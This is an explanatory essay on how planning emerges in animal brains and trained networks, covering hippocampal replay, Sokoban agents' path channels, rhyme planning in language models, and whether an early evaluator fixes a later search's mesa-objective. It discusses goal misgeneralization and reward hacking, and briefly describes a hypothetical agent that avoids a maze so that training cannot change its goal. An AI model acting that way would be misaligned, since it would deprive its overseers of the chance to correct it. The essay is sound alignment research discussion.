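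Before the rats set off for home, these sequences tended to run from their current location to the goal. They predicted the route the rats then took, even for new combinations of start and goal, so the rats weren't just replaying one remembered journey. Like the future moves in Leela's chess network, a sequence that predicts a single route is evidence of lookahead, but it doesn't show that the rat scored several routes and chose the best. The hippocampus may not always be necessary, since *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a functional one could take new routes to a familiar goal.

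Place cells also replay past paths during rest and sleep, which probably helps to preserve memories. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found evidence that replay serves both planning and memory in people. Before a choice, participants replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After they learned the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently.

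A theory published by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw in 2018 connects these uses. As *Exploring replay* explains, it treats each replayed step as an update to a stored action value, as in Dyna. The benefit of updating a particular step is

$$\text{benefit} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is the extra reward the animal would get on each visit to a place because the update improves its choice there. Need is how often it expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less. The benefit of an update is its gain multiplied by the need. If an update raises the robot's expected reward at the junction from 0.47 to 0.70, and the need is 4, the benefit is 0.92. An update with a gain of 0.5 at a place with a need of 0.1 has a benefit of 0.05. An update that changes no choices has no gain, and therefore no benefit.

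After an unexpected reward, replaying the step that led to it brings the most gain, followed by the step before that, so replay runs backward. Before a journey, the need is greatest for the places ahead, so replay tends to run forward. Rats show both patterns. If the theory is right, planning could have developed from replay that updated habits, because the same process becomes planning when it happens just before a decision.

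The theory describes the best memories to replay, but an animal can't easily know the benefit of an update before making it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* proposes a method that avoids this problem by choosing memories based on how often the animal has had an experience and how places connect. In simulations, this method leads to learning almost as good as replaying the best memories. An early version of replay could therefore have been useful even if it didn't select memories accurately.

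In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar studied how a network might learn when to plan. Their network navigated mazes and could either move or spend time on a rollout, an imagined sequence of actions drawn from its own policy. It learned to use rollouts when the benefit justified the delay. The researchers compare the network to the prefrontal cortex and its rollouts to replay in the hippocampus. They built in the ability to run rollouts, so the network only had to learn when to use them and how to respond to the results.

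### Values that support learning but not choice

An evaluator can be important to a planning brain without directly selecting actions. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) showed this with a two-step task for rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port was paired with a different outcome port, which lit up 80% of the time. Otherwise, the other outcome port lit up. The rat then entered the lit port and got water with a probability of 80% or 20%, depending on the port. The better outcome port changed at unpredictable times.

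In this design, the rat learns the value of each outcome port but chooses between the choice ports. It can compute the value of a choice port by weighting the outcome ports' values by their probabilities. If the outcome ports are worth 0.7 and 0.3, the choice port that leads to the better one 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38. A model that plans this way fitted the rats' choices well, and adding stored values for the choice ports didn't improve the fit.

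The researchers recorded 477 single neurons or small groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that many neuroscientists associate with value. The activity of 36% varied with the value of the outcome port, while the activity of only 7% varied with the difference in value between the choice ports, the quantity the rat needed for its decision.

They then used light to silence the region on a small share of trials. Silencing it when the rat received the outcome made the next choice less consistent with planning, but silencing it between the outcome and the next choice had no detectable effect.

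To find out what the silencing had disrupted, Miller and colleagues simulated three possibilities. Disrupting the comparison between choice ports would weaken the influence of all past rewards. Disrupting the response to the latest reward would weaken only that reward's influence. Disrupting the old value estimate during learning would weaken the influence of earlier rewards, because that estimate is the rat's summary of them. The rats matched this last pattern. The latest reward still affected their next choice normally, but rewards from the two preceding trials affected it less.

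The orbitofrontal cortex therefore acted somewhat like the critic in actor-critic training, which improves later choices without making them. Its outcome values were necessary for normal planning, but they did not directly determine the rat's actions. Some other part of the brain computed and compared the values of the choice ports.

This may not hold for every species or task. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found many orbitofrontal neurons that encoded the difference in value between two options. Miller and colleagues also cite experiments on monkeys and mice in which disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex changed choices on the same trial. They suggest that the region might help whenever an animal updates its strategy. Animals do this after an outcome in their task, but may do it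 just before the choice in tasks that offer new combinations of rewards.

### When planning is worth its cost

Planning takes time, and the number of possible futures grows quickly. An animal that can move in four directions has 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. Mugan and MacIver used a simulation to find out where planning would help prey escape a predator.

The prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator was about 1.5 times as fast as the prey, chased it three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. Prey that planned used Monte Carlo tree search to imagine up to 5,000 states before each move. Prey that relied on habit chose a complete path that had worked before and followed it regardless of what the predator did.

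In open grids, which represented open water, prey that could see farther survived more often. But habit worked about as well as planning, since most successful paths followed the edges. In grids with obstacles, planning was clearly better at medium clutter, where prey could hide and take different routes as the predator moved. It had no significant advantage in nearly open or very crowded grids. Limiting the prey's vision to a few cells also removed the advantage at medium clutter, because the prey often didn't know where the predator was.

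Prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones survived about as often as prey that always planned. This pattern resembles the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which the brain switches to search when stored values become unreliable.

Planning helped most in grids that resembled savannas, with patches of open ground and cover. Mugan and MacIver estimate that vertebrates could see about 100 times farther after they moved onto land, some 380 million years ago. They argue that longer-range vision and patchy habitats gave planning an advantage it rarely had in water.

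The simulation probably exaggerates this advantage, because its habits couldn't respond to the predator. A policy with learned action values could turn away from an approaching predator without simulating the future. The researchers also gave the prey a perfect map, an accurate model of the predator and a complete search procedure. They tested whether a finished planner would survive more often, which leaves open how evolution could have produced one. The result fits Vendrov's exception for randomized mazes, since search was most useful where no fixed response worked well.

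### What living species can reveal about the order

Comparisons between species suggest that some of what planning relies on evolved before planning did. Lampreys have basal ganglia, and fish and reptiles seem to have mental maps, but the clearest evidence of planning comes from mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning first helped mammals' ancestors find routes through fairly stable surroundings, and that the animals could later follow these routes by habit. Planning around moving predators or prey would have come later, and the same circuits might eventually have served non-spatial purposes.

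This sequence is plausible, but most of it is inference. Lampreys and fish have been evolving for as long as mammals have, so their brains are not copies of ancestral ones. Fish may also plan in ways that experiments have missed. Groupers hunt cooperatively with moray eels, for example, and triggerfish hunt more flexibly than most fish. Reptiles are hard to explain by vision alone, because many live on land and see well but show little evidence of planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest that smaller brains and slower neural computation may have limited their planning.

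Birds and mammals both appear to plan with a hippocampus and a region that works like the prefrontal cortex. If their common ancestor couldn't plan, a similar combination evolved at least twice, which would suggest that it isn't extremely difficult to evolve. If the ancestor could plan, the two groups provide only one example. Jumping spiders and cephalopods, such as octopuses, may be further examples with very different brains. Unlike the record of the digital organisms' ancestors, these comparisons can't show whether every intermediate stage was useful.

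Changes during an animal's life can't fill this gap. A rat that learns to press a lever plans at first and later forms a habit, whereas in the proposed evolutionary history habits came before planning. The rat can start by planning because evolution has already given it connected circuits that predict, evaluate and select. Evolution also supplied part of the evaluator. The sodium-deprived rats had never learned that salt was good for them, but they inherited brains that made it attractive when they needed it.

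Training a neural network has features of both evolution and learning. Gradient descent adjusts connections gradually, as learning does, but a network that starts from random weights must also develop the circuits that a newborn rat inherits. Experiments on rats are therefore better evidence about how existing parts can work together than about whether training would build and connect them.

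## How planning is laid out inside trained networks

Planning and habit seem to depend on different circuits in a rat's brain. Gradient descent might divide a network similarly, or it might spread prediction, evaluation and selection over the same weights. The most detailed evidence comes from small networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, because researchers have traced much of their planning to particular weights.

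### A network that learned to push boxes

The player in Sokoban can't pull boxes, so some mistakes, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, are permanent. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so a plan can keep developing while the agent acts. The network learns by actor-critic training. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It has no built-in world model or search procedure, yet it rivals planning agents such as MuZero. It also solves more levels if it can compute for longer before its first move, which is one possible sign of search.

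*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what one trained copy computes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The numbers in 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, represent planned moves. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others later ones, so the network can plan to push one box down through a square after another box has crossed it.

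The researchers cleared the activity that the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. This cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

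Editing the box-movement channels made the agent choose a different move in 86.3% of cases. Editing the agent-movement channels did so in only 53.2%, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

### How the network builds a plan

The network constructs its plan in five overlapping stages:

1. Weights that read the board activate path channels next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
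2. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these short paths. A box that moves right arrives one square further on, so the forward kernel activates that next square. Backward kernels do the reverse from the targets. Separate, weaker kernels make turns, so a path usually runs straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. The same kernels also spread these values back along the path and erase it.
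4. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on each square until the strongest one wins.
5. The network copies the box's path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It then reads off the move at the agent's own position.

A simplified example shows how one set of weights can both extend and erase a path. Take a corridor of four squares, and let a(x) be the activation of the "box right" channel at square x. At every step, the first three squares change by the rule

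$$a(x) \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}a(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(x+1)$$

If the fourth square holds a target, it stays at +1, and no path exists yet. If it is a wall, it stays at −1, and a path has already grown from the box to the wall.

| Steps | Squares 1, 2 and 3, with a target | Squares 1, 2 and 3, with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.40, −0.20, −0.80 |
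| 5 | 0.50, 0.81, 0.97 | −0.20, −0.70, −0.95 |

The target creates a path back to the box, while the wall removes a path, starting from the path's far end. The two cases differ only in the sign at the fourth square.

In a large level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, a path growing backward from a target similarly ran into a dead end. Negative values spread from the wall to the last junction, erasing the path, and a new path grew from there in another direction and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned path went straight through the wall. They repeated this test on transitions from 512 levels. Removing the negative value prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The lower figure is probably because negative values have other uses in short-term channels, such as the competition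 between directions.

A test of that competition used a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route was still active after a few steps, but without the inhibitory weights both stayed active.

### Which weights do which job

All three parts of search are present in some form. The extension kernels act as part of a world model, since they encode where a push moves a box, and the negative values mark impossible moves. But the network doesn't seem to predict a complete new board, whereas MuZero's search predicts a complete hidden state.

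The activations resemble action values. Each belongs to a square and a direction, and tends to be high if pushing that way leads to a target and negative if it leads to a dead end. In the corridor the resemblance is exact, because the rule is the temporal-difference update with α = ½, γ = 1 and no rewards along the way. A temporal-difference learner corrects its stored values over many trips, whereas the network corrects its activations before it moves. The real activations differ from proper action values in some ways. For instance, they leave out the penalty for each step.

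The inhibitory weights do most of the selecting, but the extension kernels affect the result by strengthening or weakening the activations being selected between. The kernels therefore contribute to prediction, evaluation and selection. Hamrick and colleagues could replace MuZero's learned world model with a true simulator without changing its evaluator. That isn't possible here, because the weights that predict where a box goes also carry the evaluation back.

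Increasing the network's recurrent weights to lengthen its paths also affected how it abandoned them. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its activations faded before long paths were complete. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve winding levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. With larger factors, the network sometimes could not backtrack from a wrong path.

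Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It nearly meets even the narrow definition of search, because it develops several partial paths, adjusts them according to where they lead and keeps the strongest. It has no list of complete plans with a score for each, and NicholasKees and janus had warned observers not to expect one.

The researchers found path channels, extension kernels and mutual inhibition in four more networks trained from different random weights, although the inhibition was less clear in some. They still don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

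### Giving the agent a different plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the agent follows its internal plan over a whole level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied a separately trained network of the same design. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

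The researchers trained small linear probes to read the agent's plans for each square, such as "push a box left from here" or "never push a box from here". They then used the directions the probes had learned to write new plans into the network. Each test level had a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and one planned move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

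| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Random control | Box takes the long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After an edit, the probes often showed that the network had filled in the rest of the long route. This is stronger evidence than a single changed move because the network used the edited squares to form a new plan.

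The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which it starts to plan an obvious route, meets an obstacle and switches to a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before acting, its internal plan predicted its later actions more accurately, but refining a single plan could have the same effect. Taufeeque's experiments at walls and junctions partly fill this gap by showing what makes the network drop one path and take another.

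### What makes a network modular

A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections within each group and few between them. In an entangled network, the same weights and activations serve several functions. Engineers usually prefer modular designs because they can change one part without disturbing the rest. But this benefit appears only when something needs to change, so it is not obvious why evolution or training would select for modularity.

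One explanation for modularity is changing goals. In earlier simulations, networks became modular when their environment kept switching between problems that combined the same subproblems in different ways. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation, that networks become modular because connections use resources. Long nerve fibres, for example, take material and energy, and a brain can save both by keeping most connections local.

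They evolved networks that took eight pixels as input and indicated whether both the left half and the right half contained certain patterns. They selected some populations only for performance. In others, they also selected for shorter connections, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time. They measured modularity as Q, the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If a network has two equally connected modules, half of the connections would fall inside them by chance, so a Q of 0.42 means that 92% are inside.

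After 25,000 generations, Q was 0.42 with connection costs and 0.18 without them. Separate modules for the left and right halves evolved in 56% of the networks with connection costs and in none of the others. The researchers then changed the task so that a pattern on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with connection costs typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others.

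Clune and colleagues also found networks with perfect performance at many levels of modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore did little to favour modular networks, and entangled solutions were common. Ordinary training resembles this condition more than the one that also penalized connections. Weight decay does penalize connections, but in proportion to their squared strength. Ten parallel connections of strength 0.1 can carry the same signal as one of strength 1 for a tenth of the penalty, so weight decay can favour spreading a function out.

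An agent's components can be so entangled that it plans without ever settling on a world model. For example, a robot might be unsure where its charger is. One model of the building, with a weight of 0.8, puts the charger on the left, and another, with a weight of 0.2, puts it on the right. The robot could adjust its plan by 0.8 toward the left and 0.2 toward the right, then draw new models and repeat. Its plan would improve, but it wouldn't store a best guess about the charger's location anywhere. This would usually take more computation than forming the guess first, so limited computation might favour separate parts.

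Little in the Sokoban network's training encouraged it to keep its parts separate. The rules and the type of goal never changed, and training did not penalize extra connections. But the network's designers limited each kernel to neighbouring squares, which may be why its plans are so easy to read.

### When a slightly longer path already pays

The claim that learned search needs a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism together is based on counting one component for each job, as an engineer would. If a single kernel does part of all three jobs, training doesn't have to build three components and then connect them.

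However, sharing weights isn't enough by itself, because most of the plateau remains. If one weight w replaces a, b and c in the three-factor loss, the loss becomes ½(1 − w³)². The weight then takes about 33 time units to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 98 for three separate parts.

Easier cases make a much bigger difference. Suppose that each step of a path multiplies its activation by w, and that a third of the boxes need one step, a third need two and a third need three:

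$$L = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[(1-w)^2 + (1-w^2)^2 + (1-w^3)^2\right]$$

Now the weight reaches 0.5 in about 1.1 time units, because the boxes that need only one step provide a slope from the start. Sokoban has similar cases, where each step is useful before the next one exists, as with the staircase functions. The agent gets a point for each box it puts on a target, so a path that extends one square further can earn more reward before the network can plan a whole level.

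Sokoban may be unusually favourable, though. A push has the same effect everywhere on the board and moves one box by one square, so a single small kernel can model it. The type of goal is also fixed. The network can handle targets in new places because their positions are in its input, but it cannot be given a different goal, such as keeping every box off the targets.

A search that accepts any goal may need separable parts. If a network had to pursue ten goals in each of ten environments, it could learn either 100 fused planners, one for each combination, or 20 components, one for each environment and one for each goal. The rats that suddenly needed salt benefited from a similar separation because they could combine an old prediction with a new value. So the claim that learned search needs all three parts together could fail for the Sokoban network and still hold for general-purpose search.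 Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with another type of network, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Planning inside language models

Language models come closer to the general case because they write about almost anything. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line that ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

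In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word later and shapes the words in between. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the larger model's features for the planned noun made "an" less likely.

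The same models planned much less in poetry. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models had a goal for the end of the line but did not use it to choose those words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more positive, calling planning for rhymes universal after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector for a different rhyme at one position near the end of the first line. In one example, a line that would have ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

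Part of the disagreement is about where the model keeps the rhyme. For each model, Maar and colleagues used either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, whichever worked better. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a different poem, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. Models that behave alike can therefore organize the task differently, and a probe can find a plan at a position where the model doesn't use it.

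None of these experiments shows a language model comparing the outcomes of several plans. Other work has looked for an evaluator. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough. Silencing 1% of the units in one early layer cut a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while silencing random units had little effect. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed.

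The selected units could form a partly separate evaluator, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. These units may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and silencing those could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the selected units to choose between options.

Looped models could reuse an evaluator, as the Sokoban network reuses its kernels. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave 260 multiple-choice questions to a model that loops through the same four layers, and read out its preferred answer after each of 30 loops. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and the new one was right 52% of the time. The model also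 took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible.

Cui and Ye call this search. However, the candidates came from the question, and the researchers didn't intervene on the model's internal state to find out why it switched, so the model may only have refined a single draft.

So far, there is little sign of one general planner with separable parts. Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities of Qwen-3 as piecemeal because choosing "an" and completing a rhyme rely on different mechanisms. They suggest that a model learns to plan for a task only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss. Training on existing text may also weaken the pressure to plan, because the text supplies the correct next word even after the model predicts a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may increase the pressure to plan.

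## Whether an earlier evaluator decides what the later search pursues

A network that learns to compare plans needs scores to compare them by. Many networks already contain an evaluator before they search, and this has led to an argument about what the later search would pursue:

1. An evaluator forms early, because predicting reward is useful even without search.
2. A search that develops later needs scores for its candidates.
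3. The existing evaluator is the cheapest source, because training only has to connect it and doesn't have to build another.
4. The search then looks for whatever that evaluator scores highly, so the evaluator's errors become part of the mesa-objective.

In the maze example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an evaluator that learned early to score red things highly would direct the later search toward them, even in mazes where the doors are blue.

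Critics and language models are evidence that evaluators can form early, although engineers give a critic its own loss. The rest of the argument is less certain. Training may correct the evaluator once a search depends on it, or the search may develop its own scores. The goal may also arrive as an input each time the network runs, or the network may contain several evaluators, each active in different situations.

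### How strongly training favours the old evaluator

A variant of the three-factor loss shows why an existing evaluator has an advantage. Suppose that a search can read an old evaluator through a connection u, or a new evaluator of quality e through a connection c. The old evaluator gives no useful score in a share h of training situations and the right score in the others. A finished new evaluator would be right everywhere:

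$$L = \frac{1-h}{2}(1-u-ce)^2 + \frac{h}{2}(1-ce)^2$$

If u, c and e all start at 0.01 and h is 10% or less, training builds most of the connection to the old evaluator within about two time units. The table shows how long the new evaluator takes to supply half the correct score.

| Training situations in which the old evaluator fails | Time |
|---|---|
| All (equivalent to having no old evaluator) | 4.6 |
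| 10% | 43 |
| 1% | 430 |
| None | Never |

The old evaluator leaves little error to train a replacement, just as a good direct response left little error to train search. Its mistakes last longer the more rarely they matter in training, and training never corrects those that don't matter there at all.

This model keeps the old evaluator fixed. In a real network, gradient descent could also repair it, probably faster than it could build a new one. But repair also requires a gradient, and there is none if the evaluator's mistakes never affect the loss. Training could therefore correct an evaluator that undervalued doors, but not one that valued red things if every door in the training mazes was red.

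### Agents that choose their own training data

In reinforcement learning, the agent's choices determine which mistakes show up in training. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gives the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A nearby maze contains a blueberry worth 100, but the agent has no reason to enter if its search scores plans by the raspberries they lead to. If it enters by accident in one episode out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 episodes include no visit, and therefore no evidence that the agent undervalues blueberries. Turner adds that an agent able to predict how training would change it might avoid the maze deliberately, to keep pursuing raspberries.

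Critics reply that such an agent would also predict the reward of 100 and go for the blueberry. Whether it would depends on how it scores its plans. MuZero's world model predicts rewards, and its search adds them to the evaluator's estimate of what follows, so an accurate prediction can outweigh a poor estimate. An agent whose search used only the old evaluator could not correct for the error this way.

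Turner argues more broadly that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, whether or not that computation is about reward. An agent trying to reach raspberries may earn as much reward in training as one trying to get reward. johnswentworth, who wrote about problem relaxation, expects the result to be more constrained. He thinks training favours compact networks, so it should produce a search with a few simple objectives. These objectives may not be the reward itself, but they must lead to nearly the best possible performance in training, so on this view too, the errors that survive are the ones that training doesn't penalize.

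### Retargeting the search

johnswentworth's 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes to "just retarget the search". It assumes that training produces a general-purpose search that can pursue many different goals, and that the network also has an internal concept of what people want. With good enough tools for understanding networks, researchers could find both and make the concept the search's goal. The essay argues that if such tools existed, this would be simpler than the elaborate alignment schemes that also rely on them.

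If he is right, an early evaluator need not fix the objective permanently. The search would have a replaceable goal, which the evaluator might supply only until something else did. Something similar may already happen when a person gives a language model a new task in its prompt.

Critics object that efficient search depends on shortcuts that work for only one goal. If a chess program had to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its estimates of the chance of winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. But johnswentworth expects many shortcuts to depend more on the environment than on the goal, as straight-line distance does in a maze.

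The old goal could also still influence which plans the network considers. The network may have time to compare only about ten plans, all proposed by a policy that learned to pursue the old goal. By the best-of-N formula, a perfect new evaluator would gain about 1.54 standard deviations over a random pick from those ten, but it couldn't choose a much better plan that the policy never proposed.

In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues tested how far they could change the goal of a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the network went by changing them. This supports the idea that a network can represent a goal in a way that researchers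 can edit, but the experiment didn't show that the network searched.

### Several evaluators in competition

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of how human values form, which casts doubt on the idea of a single inherited evaluator. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes values as shards, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard that affects later decisions about friends.

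A simple shard might only trigger a movement, such as reaching for juice. As the world model improves, the shard can respond to predictions as well, and support a plan to fetch juice from the next room. When several shards are active, each favours or opposes plans, and the planner has to settle on one that is coherent. If vᵢ is the score that shard i gives to a plan, and wᵢ is how active the shard is in context x, a simple version of the total is

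$$V(\text{plan}, x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,v_i(\text{plan})$$

Suppose a robot has one shard for charging and another for delivering parcels. One plan scores 1 for charging and 0 for delivery, and another scores 0 for charging and 1 for delivery. When the battery is low, charging has a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.3, so the robot charges. When the battery is full, charging has a weight of 0.1 and delivery 0.3, so it delivers parcels. The same search pursues different things depending on the battery level.

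The total is still a function that scores plans, so a single evaluator with the context as an input could produce the same behaviour. The two designs differ in the network's structure. If the shards are separate, changing one should affect plans only in situations where it is active. Under shard theory, a search can therefore inherit earlier errors, but from several sources, and a mistake in one shard need not affect everything the agent does.

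Turner also thinks it would be wasteful to search for ways to achieve a single fixed objective in every situation, because cached responses could save computation. johnswentworth replied that caching is compatible with a general-purpose problem-solver, so part of the disagreement is about terms. They still disagree about whether a network with such a problem-solver would have the same small set of goals in every context. A compact network is consistent with either view, because a network could also save space by storing one procedure that generates a suitable goal for each situation.

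### Where the Sokoban network gets its scores

The Sokoban network had a critic throughout its training, so if the inheritance argument is right, its planning should use the critic's values. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the scores that select a path are in the path channels, where the network builds its plans. They think the critic's output, the value head, probably just counts the active squares in those channels. If so, the critic's output depends on the plan, and the search has its own scores.

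The training record is too incomplete to rule out that an earlier evaluator shaped what the later search pursues. The inhibitory weights that let one direction suppress the others had the wrong pattern for the first 10 million steps, then changed quickly and had the right one by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers didn't track the value head over this period, so an early evaluator might have helped form the path scores and later become a readout of the finished plan.

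The path scores also leave out the reward's penalty of 0.1 per step, so a longer path doesn't score lower for its length. The network still usually picks short paths, because its plans grow one square at a time. The shorter path tends to connect the box to the target first, and it then suppresses the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7 to separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of how quickly it is connected. They wrote most of both routes into the network's internal state, leaving two squares to fill in on each. The network chose the longer route, which incurs at least 0.6 more in penalties. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

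The network's mesa-objective therefore differs from its base objective, although Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference benign. On ordinary levels, the route that connects first is usually the shortest. Someone applying the inheritance argument would look for such differences in the evaluator, but here the preference for short paths comes from how quickly the network extends candidate paths. Correcting only the evaluator's scores could leave part of the objective unchanged.

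Behaviour alone is even less informative about where an agent's objective is located. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, a failure called goal misgeneralization. An agent might do this because its search uses a faulty evaluator, but a policy with no evaluator could do the same if it had learned to move right.

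### Reusing a discarded critic

Engineers have tested by hand whether a search can use an evaluator that formed earlier. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critics from PPO training and used each one as the evaluator in a Monte Carlo tree search over text, with the trained policy suggesting the next tokens.

In one task, a model had to continue a negative opening with positive text. Before choosing each token, the program ran 50 simulations and considered up to 50 possible next tokens at each point. The program had no access to the original reward, so it used the critic even for finished texts. The table shows how often the continuation was positive, according to an automatic classifier.

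| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52% |
| Critic picks the best of 50 complete texts | 51% |
| Critic compares next tokens, without a tree | 62% |
| Tree search with the reward model as evaluator | 81% |
| Tree search with the critic as evaluator | 87% |
| Policy alone, after much longer training | 86% |

The critic was useless for choosing among complete texts, probably because PPO trains it only on unfinished ones. It guided a tree search better than the reward model, which had learned to judge complete texts. The longer-trained policy was almost as successful as the search, but its text was less fluent by the automatic measure.

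Tree search also reduced the toxicity of a model's most toxic continuations by 34%. The gains on the other two tasks were small. Accuracy on commonsense questions rose by 0.4 points when the model wrote its own background knowledge, and people preferred a chatbot's replies somewhat more often.

These results support the claim that a later search can get its scores from an existing evaluator with little extra work. The researchers didn't need to train a new evaluator, but they did have to change the starting values in the search tree, because the critic's values could be so large that a standard search hardly explored. The experiment doesn't show that gradient descent would connect a search to an existing evaluator, because engineers wrote the search and supplied the critic to it.

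Liu and colleagues also found signs that the search improved what the critic measured at the expense of other qualities. People judged the search's positive continuations more positive than the policy's in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%. But they judged the policy's text more relevant to the opening in 44% of comparisons, and the search's in 37%. When the goal was negative text, the gap in relevance widened to 50% against 30%, and people also found the policy's text more fluent.

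PPO had trained the critic on the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original language model, and the search applied the same penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that leaving the penalty out of the search increases the risk of reward hacking, getting a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Reusing an evaluator can therefore be riskier if the later search drops a penalty that was used in training it.

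### Why search makes an evaluator's errors more costly

Because selection favours overrated candidates, even rare errors can determine the outcome of a large search. Suppose a robot's evaluator scores 99% of possible routes correctly, and their worth is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The other 1% lead through a glass door that the evaluator mistakes for an opening, so it scores them 1 when they are worth 0. If the robot proposes routes at random and takes the highest-scoring one, the results are as follows.

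| Routes compared | Chance of choosing the glass door | Average worth of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.33 |
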